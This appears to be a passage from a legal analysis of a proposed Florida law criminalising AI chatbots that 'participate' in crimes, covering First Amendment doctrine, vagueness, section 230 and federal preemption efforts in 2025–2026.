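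Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, despite the Supreme Court's ruling for Twitter in *Taamneh*. Garcia had alleged that Google tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs and that its staff had studied the dangers of the underlying technology. If courts applied that reasoning in criminal cases, a cloud host that built a custom service for a chatbot company would face more risk than one that rented out standard machines. But even in this civil case, Conway required Garcia to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it was reckless.

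The next Florida ruling may come in a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting. Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported in September. Joshi replied that the First Amendment did not protect the company, according to Law360.

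### Is chatbot output speech?

The main argument against First Amendment protection for chatbot output is that speech expresses what somebody means, and a language model doesn't mean anything by its output. Garcia's lawyers accused the company of trying to extend the First Amendment beyond "expressions of human volition", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* takes the same view, relying on a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues that described a language model as stitching together word sequences according to probability, "without any reference to meaning".

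Goldman thinks this confuses whether a chatbot's output is speech with whose speech it is. Strings of words are obviously speech, he argues, and the only real uncertainty is who the speaker is. EFF, a digital rights group, told the court in a joint brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology that the speakers include the chatbot's developers. Developers choose the training data, write the chatbot's standing instructions and tell human raters which answers to reward, such as those that agree with the scientific consensus on climate change. The user's instructions also shape the answer.

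Conway had drawn on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 social media case. Barrett wondered whether a platform's removal of hateful posts would still express a human judgement if the platform left the decision to an AI tool. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Barrett's question has little to do with Character.AI, which writes new text instead of sorting other people's posts. It says the 2011 Supreme Court decision protecting video games is a better guide, because chatbots also communicate ideas through characters and dialogue. FIRE, a free speech group, likewise argued that Conway's order broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

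Users' right to receive information does not depend on who the speaker is. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans file a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether foreign governments had any. A Floridian might likewise have a right to read a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot has no free speech rights.

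Goldman is uneasy about using this right to defend a product the listener was allegedly addicted to. Claiming that a gunman had a right to learn how to fire his shotgun would be even stranger. The right matters mainly for novelists and other innocent users whose questions a company might also refuse to answer for fear of prosecution.

Those who say the output is protected have the stronger argument. If it were not speech at all, Florida could make it a crime for a chatbot to criticise the governor without violating the First Amendment. EFF makes a similar point about chatbots that criticise a presidential administration, and Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what answers AI may give. In Uthmeier's contrary description, quoted by The Capitolist, AI sounds like an accomplice that "picks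 the hour, chooses the place, and walks someone through the plan", but a chatbot does all of those things with words.

The company could win this point and still lose the case. EFF accepts that states can regulate chatbots if they fit the rules to the harm, and some speech that helps people commit crimes has no First Amendment protection. If the chatbot's answers were protected, a law that punished the company for their content would normally have to survive strict scrutiny. The state would have to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which states seldom manage to do.

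### When a state can punish speech that helps a crime

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can punish people for urging others to break the law only if they aim to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence as a means of political reform after he said at a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. The Court reversed his conviction.

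ChatGPT's published answers to Phoenix Ikner would not meet this test. The shooting followed the last answer closely enough to count as imminent, but none of the answers urged him to attack anyone.

But under a rule separate from *Brandenburg*, the First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of a crime, such as a bank clerk telling robbers the combination of the safe. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1949 to union members who picketed a Missouri ice company to force it into an illegal boycott. The rule also explains why states can punish conspiracy and hiring a killer.

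The rule that speech integral to a crime is unprotected must have limits. Otherwise, a legislature could ban any speech by making it a crime and then declaring the speech integral to that crime. Uthmeier's proposal partly avoids this problem because burglary and murder are already crimes. Prosecutors would still have to explain what made the company a party to the burglary, and not just the source of a fact the burglar used. In the two leading cases on helping criminals with words, the courts made that distinction based on intent.

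### Rice v. Paladin Enterprises and United States v. Hansen

In 1993 a contract killer murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired him. The killer had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Enterprises, and had followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

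The trial judge ruled for Paladin because the book did not incite imminent violence under *Brandenburg*. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court reversed, holding that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime but not detailed instructions supplied to help criminals. Paladin settled in 1999, before the case went to trial.

Paladin had accepted for the sake of argument that it intended to help murderers, so that it could get a ruling on the First Amendment before trial. The court relied heavily on this unusual concession. It suggested that the First Amendment might well bar liability when a publisher merely knew, or could have foreseen, that a reader would misuse its information. Otherwise, someone who wrote a chemistry textbook might be liable if a reader used it to make a bomb.

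In some ways, a chatbot is more like a personal accomplice than a book is. ChatGPT answered the question Ikner asked, minutes before the attack, while *Hit Man* gave every reader the same text. But Paladin sold a book about murder to people who wanted one. OpenAI offers a general-purpose product and would never concede that it meant to help killers.

Helaman Hansen, the defendant in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), collected nearly $2 million by falsely telling hundreds of noncitizens that they could become US citizens if American adults adopted them. A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to live in the country unlawfully. Hansen argued that the law was overbroad, meaning that it banned so much protected speech that courts should strike it down entirely. Read literally, the law might cover a grandmother who told her undocumented grandson that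 she hoped he would stay.

The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, but only after reading it narrowly. Justice Barrett wrote that "encourages or induces" had a specialised meaning in criminal law, limited to soliciting an offence or helping with it. Both require an intent to bring about the unlawful act. Read this way, the law did not apply to the grandmother and covered little protected speech.

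If Uthmeier's bill punished only companies that intended to help a crime, *Hansen* would make it fairly secure against a First Amendment challenge, but the bill would be nearly useless against a company whose chatbot answers automatically. If the bill required less than intent, a court could strike it down or read an intent requirement into it, as Justice Barrett did with the federal law in *Hansen*. Reading in that requirement would save the statute but rule out most of the prosecutions Uthmeier wants to bring.

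### Whether Florida could require less than intent

Neither case holds that the First Amendment always requires intent. The *Rice* court only suggested that it does, and the *Hansen* majority avoided the question by interpreting the statute. Other Supreme Court decisions indicate what mental state short of intent Florida might be able to require.

Strict liability would very probably fail under the First Amendment. In *Smith v. California* (1959), a bookseller had been convicted of stocking an obscene book under a Los Angeles ordinance that did not require proof that he knew what was in it. The Court struck down the ordinance even though obscene books have no First Amendment protection. It reasoned that a bookseller who could be jailed for an obscene book he had not read would sell only books he had read, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. An AI company that was strictly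 liable for every answer that helped a criminal would have a similar reason to refuse ordinary questions, such as those about market opening hours.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) also casts doubt on negligence as a standard for criminal liability. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of frightening messages, and Colorado convicted him on proof that a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state had to prove he was at least reckless about whether others would see his messages as threats. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people who fear misjudging how others will take their words may hold back lawful speech too.

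*Counterman* also gives Florida its best argument for a recklessness standard. Kagan explained that incitement requires intent because it is close to political advocacy, which the First Amendment protects most strongly, while recklessness is enough for threats because they are further from it. Instructions for forcing a patio door are not political advocacy either, so Florida could argue that recklessness should be enough for them too. Companies would answer that Counterman wrote his own messages and knew what they contained, while a company's managers would have known only that their chatbot sometimes gave dangerous answers. A court could accept either argument. A bill that required recklessness and applied only when the user had stated a criminal plan would have a much better chance of being upheld than one that covered every answer useful for a crime.

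Suicide poses a separate problem because it is not a crime, so encouraging it is not part of a crime. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. In his case, the Minnesota Supreme Court in 2014 struck down the parts of a state law that made it a crime to encourage or advise suicide. The court upheld the ban on assisting suicide, which could include giving instructions. Florida judges do not have to follow that decision, but it suggests that a ban on chatbots that encourage suicide would be easier to challenge than a ban on chatbots that explain how to do it.

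### The objection to "participates"

A company could also challenge the law as too vague under the due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. A criminal statute must tell ordinary people what it forbids and must not leave police and prosecutors free to decide case by case whom to charge. This objection is separate from the free speech one, because a law that made companies strictly liable for every answer a criminal used would be clear but would still punish too much speech.

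The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) to a Florida city's vagrancy ordinance that covered "rogues and vagabonds", "common night walkers" and many others. Police had used it to arrest two couples driving to a nightclub for "prowling by auto". The Court unanimously struck down the ordinance because people could not tell what it prohibited and the police could use it against almost anyone they disliked.

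The word "participates", from the CBS News account of Uthmeier's proposal, raises a similar problem. A chatbot might translate a blackmailer's letter into Spanish, correct the spelling in a fraudster's email, or remind a burglar of an appointment with his accomplice. In each case it is unclear whether the chatbot has participated in the crime, so a company could not know which features to change.

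The word "participate" would not necessarily make the bill unconstitutionally vague. Florida's racketeering law uses it too, but requires a defendant to participate through a pattern of listed crimes, which makes it much clearer what to avoid. Uthmeier's bill could do the same by listing the offences it covered and the kinds of help that counted. Requiring a mental state, such as knowledge of a danger, would also help, because a company that knew of the danger could hardly say the law took it by surprise. But a ban on "knowingly participating" would still leave the company guessing what counted as participation.

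Florida's courts could interpret a vague statute narrowly, but a federal judge has less freedom to do so because only state courts can settle what a state law means. Companies might therefore prefer to ask a federal court to block the law before any prosecution.

### Section 230

Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 so that websites could host other people's words without being legally responsible for them. It bars anyone from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a Facebook user posts a guide to burglary, section 230 normally protects Facebook, while the user remains liable.

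Section 230's exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes, although people often say it covers state crimes too. One clause preserves the enforcement of every "Federal criminal statute". Another lets states enforce laws that are consistent with section 230 and forbids liability under inconsistent state or local ones. Congress presumably did not want websites to face fifty different criminal codes.

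The classified advertising site Backpage relied on section 230's bar on inconsistent state laws in 2012, when a federal judge blocked a Washington State law that made it a crime to publish certain sex advertisements involving minors. In 2018 Congress amended section 230 to allow state prosecutions for some sex-trafficking offences, which would have been unnecessary if the section did not limit state prosecutions. No similar exception covers chatbots, so if section 230 protects their answers, it would override the crime Uthmeier proposes.

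Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act probably does not protect most AI chatbot companies. A company loses protection if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and when a chatbot composes an answer, no other person has written it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside the law for this reason, and two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have taken the same position. The Supreme Court has not decided the issue.

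A company could reply that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, or that the user supplied the important information in his question. These arguments seem weak when the model produces a new plan, but stronger when it quotes an existing source. If the chatbot copied a line from the market's website to tell the Orlando robber when the market closed, the company could plausibly say that it had merely passed on information the market provided.

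Section 230 might help the other companies behind the Tampa burglar's app more than it helps the model's developer. An app store or cloud host carries answers that another company's system produced, much as Facebook carries its users' posts. If the bill covered everyone who "distributes" a chatbot, an app store could argue that section 230 overrode that part of the bill. The business that built the home-repair app would have a weaker claim to immunity, because its standing instructions helped shape the answers.

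A bill aimed at a company's own design might avoid section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast a user was moving, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because it concerned Snap's own product, not anything a user had posted. A case over a chatbot released without adequate safeguards could be similar.

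AI companies also risk contradicting themselves if they invoke both the First Amendment and section 230. A company would like to argue that its chatbot's answers express its own choices for First Amendment purposes, but that they are someone else's information under section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court used the First Amendment argument to reject section 230 immunity, holding that TikTok's video recommendations were its own speech. Goldman notes that the defendants in Garcia's case could avoid saying whether they were publishers by relying on listeners' rights.

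Character Technologies did not make section 230 a core argument when it asked Conway to dismiss the suit. In the complaint against OpenAI, Joshi argues in advance that section 230 does not apply, according to Rinkerman, so the Tallahassee court may have to address the issue.

### Trump's order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, and Florida House leaders cited federal action when they refused to pass AI bills in 2026. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump objects to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a minimally burdensome national standard. An executive order directs federal officials, but it cannot repeal a state crime or stop a Florida prosecutor from charging one. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal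 regulation can override a state law, and a court has to agree that it does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, takes the same position.

Among other ways to put pressure on states, Trump told the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument would be hard to make against Uthmeier's law if it covered only crimes in Florida, or chatbots offered to people there. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The task force could also raise the First Amendment, which would be its strongest argument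 against a strict liability law.

Florida could also lose federal money. States whose AI laws the Commerce Department identifies as "onerous" are to lose part of their remaining federal broadband funding, as far as federal law allows. Agencies must also consider whether they can reserve other grants for states that do not pass conflicting AI laws or that agree not to enforce them. Congress controls federal spending, so Florida could challenge a condition that Congress had not authorised, but legislators might still hesitate to risk the money.

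Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain in a policy statement when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". This gives companies a weak argument against Uthmeier's law. They might say the law makes chatbots alter truthful outputs, since accurate advice about forcing a door is truthful. But a chatbot that refuses to help a burglar deceives nobody, and the policy statement could not by itself extend the ban.

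The order's exception for child safety applies only to the law Trump's advisers recommend to Congress, which should not override "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. The exception does not stop the task force from suing over a state child safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. Most of Uthmeier's proposal would fall outside the exception because the proposal protects victims of any age from users of any age. A separate offence for chatbots that endanger children would fit the exception better.

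### Congress

Congress, unlike Trump, could bar states from enforcing some or all of their AI laws, including criminal ones, even after Florida had passed Uthmeier's proposal. It has not come close to agreeing to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The most detailed attempt since then is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published on 4 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*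 (2026).

GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the suspension as covering state laws "related to AI development", which would make Uthmeier's bill difficult to draft. Punishing a company for how it trained and released its chatbot would give the bill its best chance of avoiding section 230, but would also make it look most like a law on AI development. If the bill instead punished the chatbot's answers, it might survive the suspension but face stronger free speech objections. Florida's existing law on principals, which applies to everyone and does not mention AI, would probably be safe in either case.

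In June, the White House was negotiating to override some state AI laws in exchange for supporting the Kids Online Safety Act and other bills. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), the White House framework would preserve states' traditional powers over fraud, child protection and consumer protection. That list does not include ordinary criminal law, although Congress might well add it. At the time, there was no agreement or bill text.

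Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September. By early December none had become a law overriding state AI laws generally, and any not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard. Florida's legislators will therefore probably begin their session in March with no federal law blocking them, but they cannot be sure that a statute they pass will stay in force.
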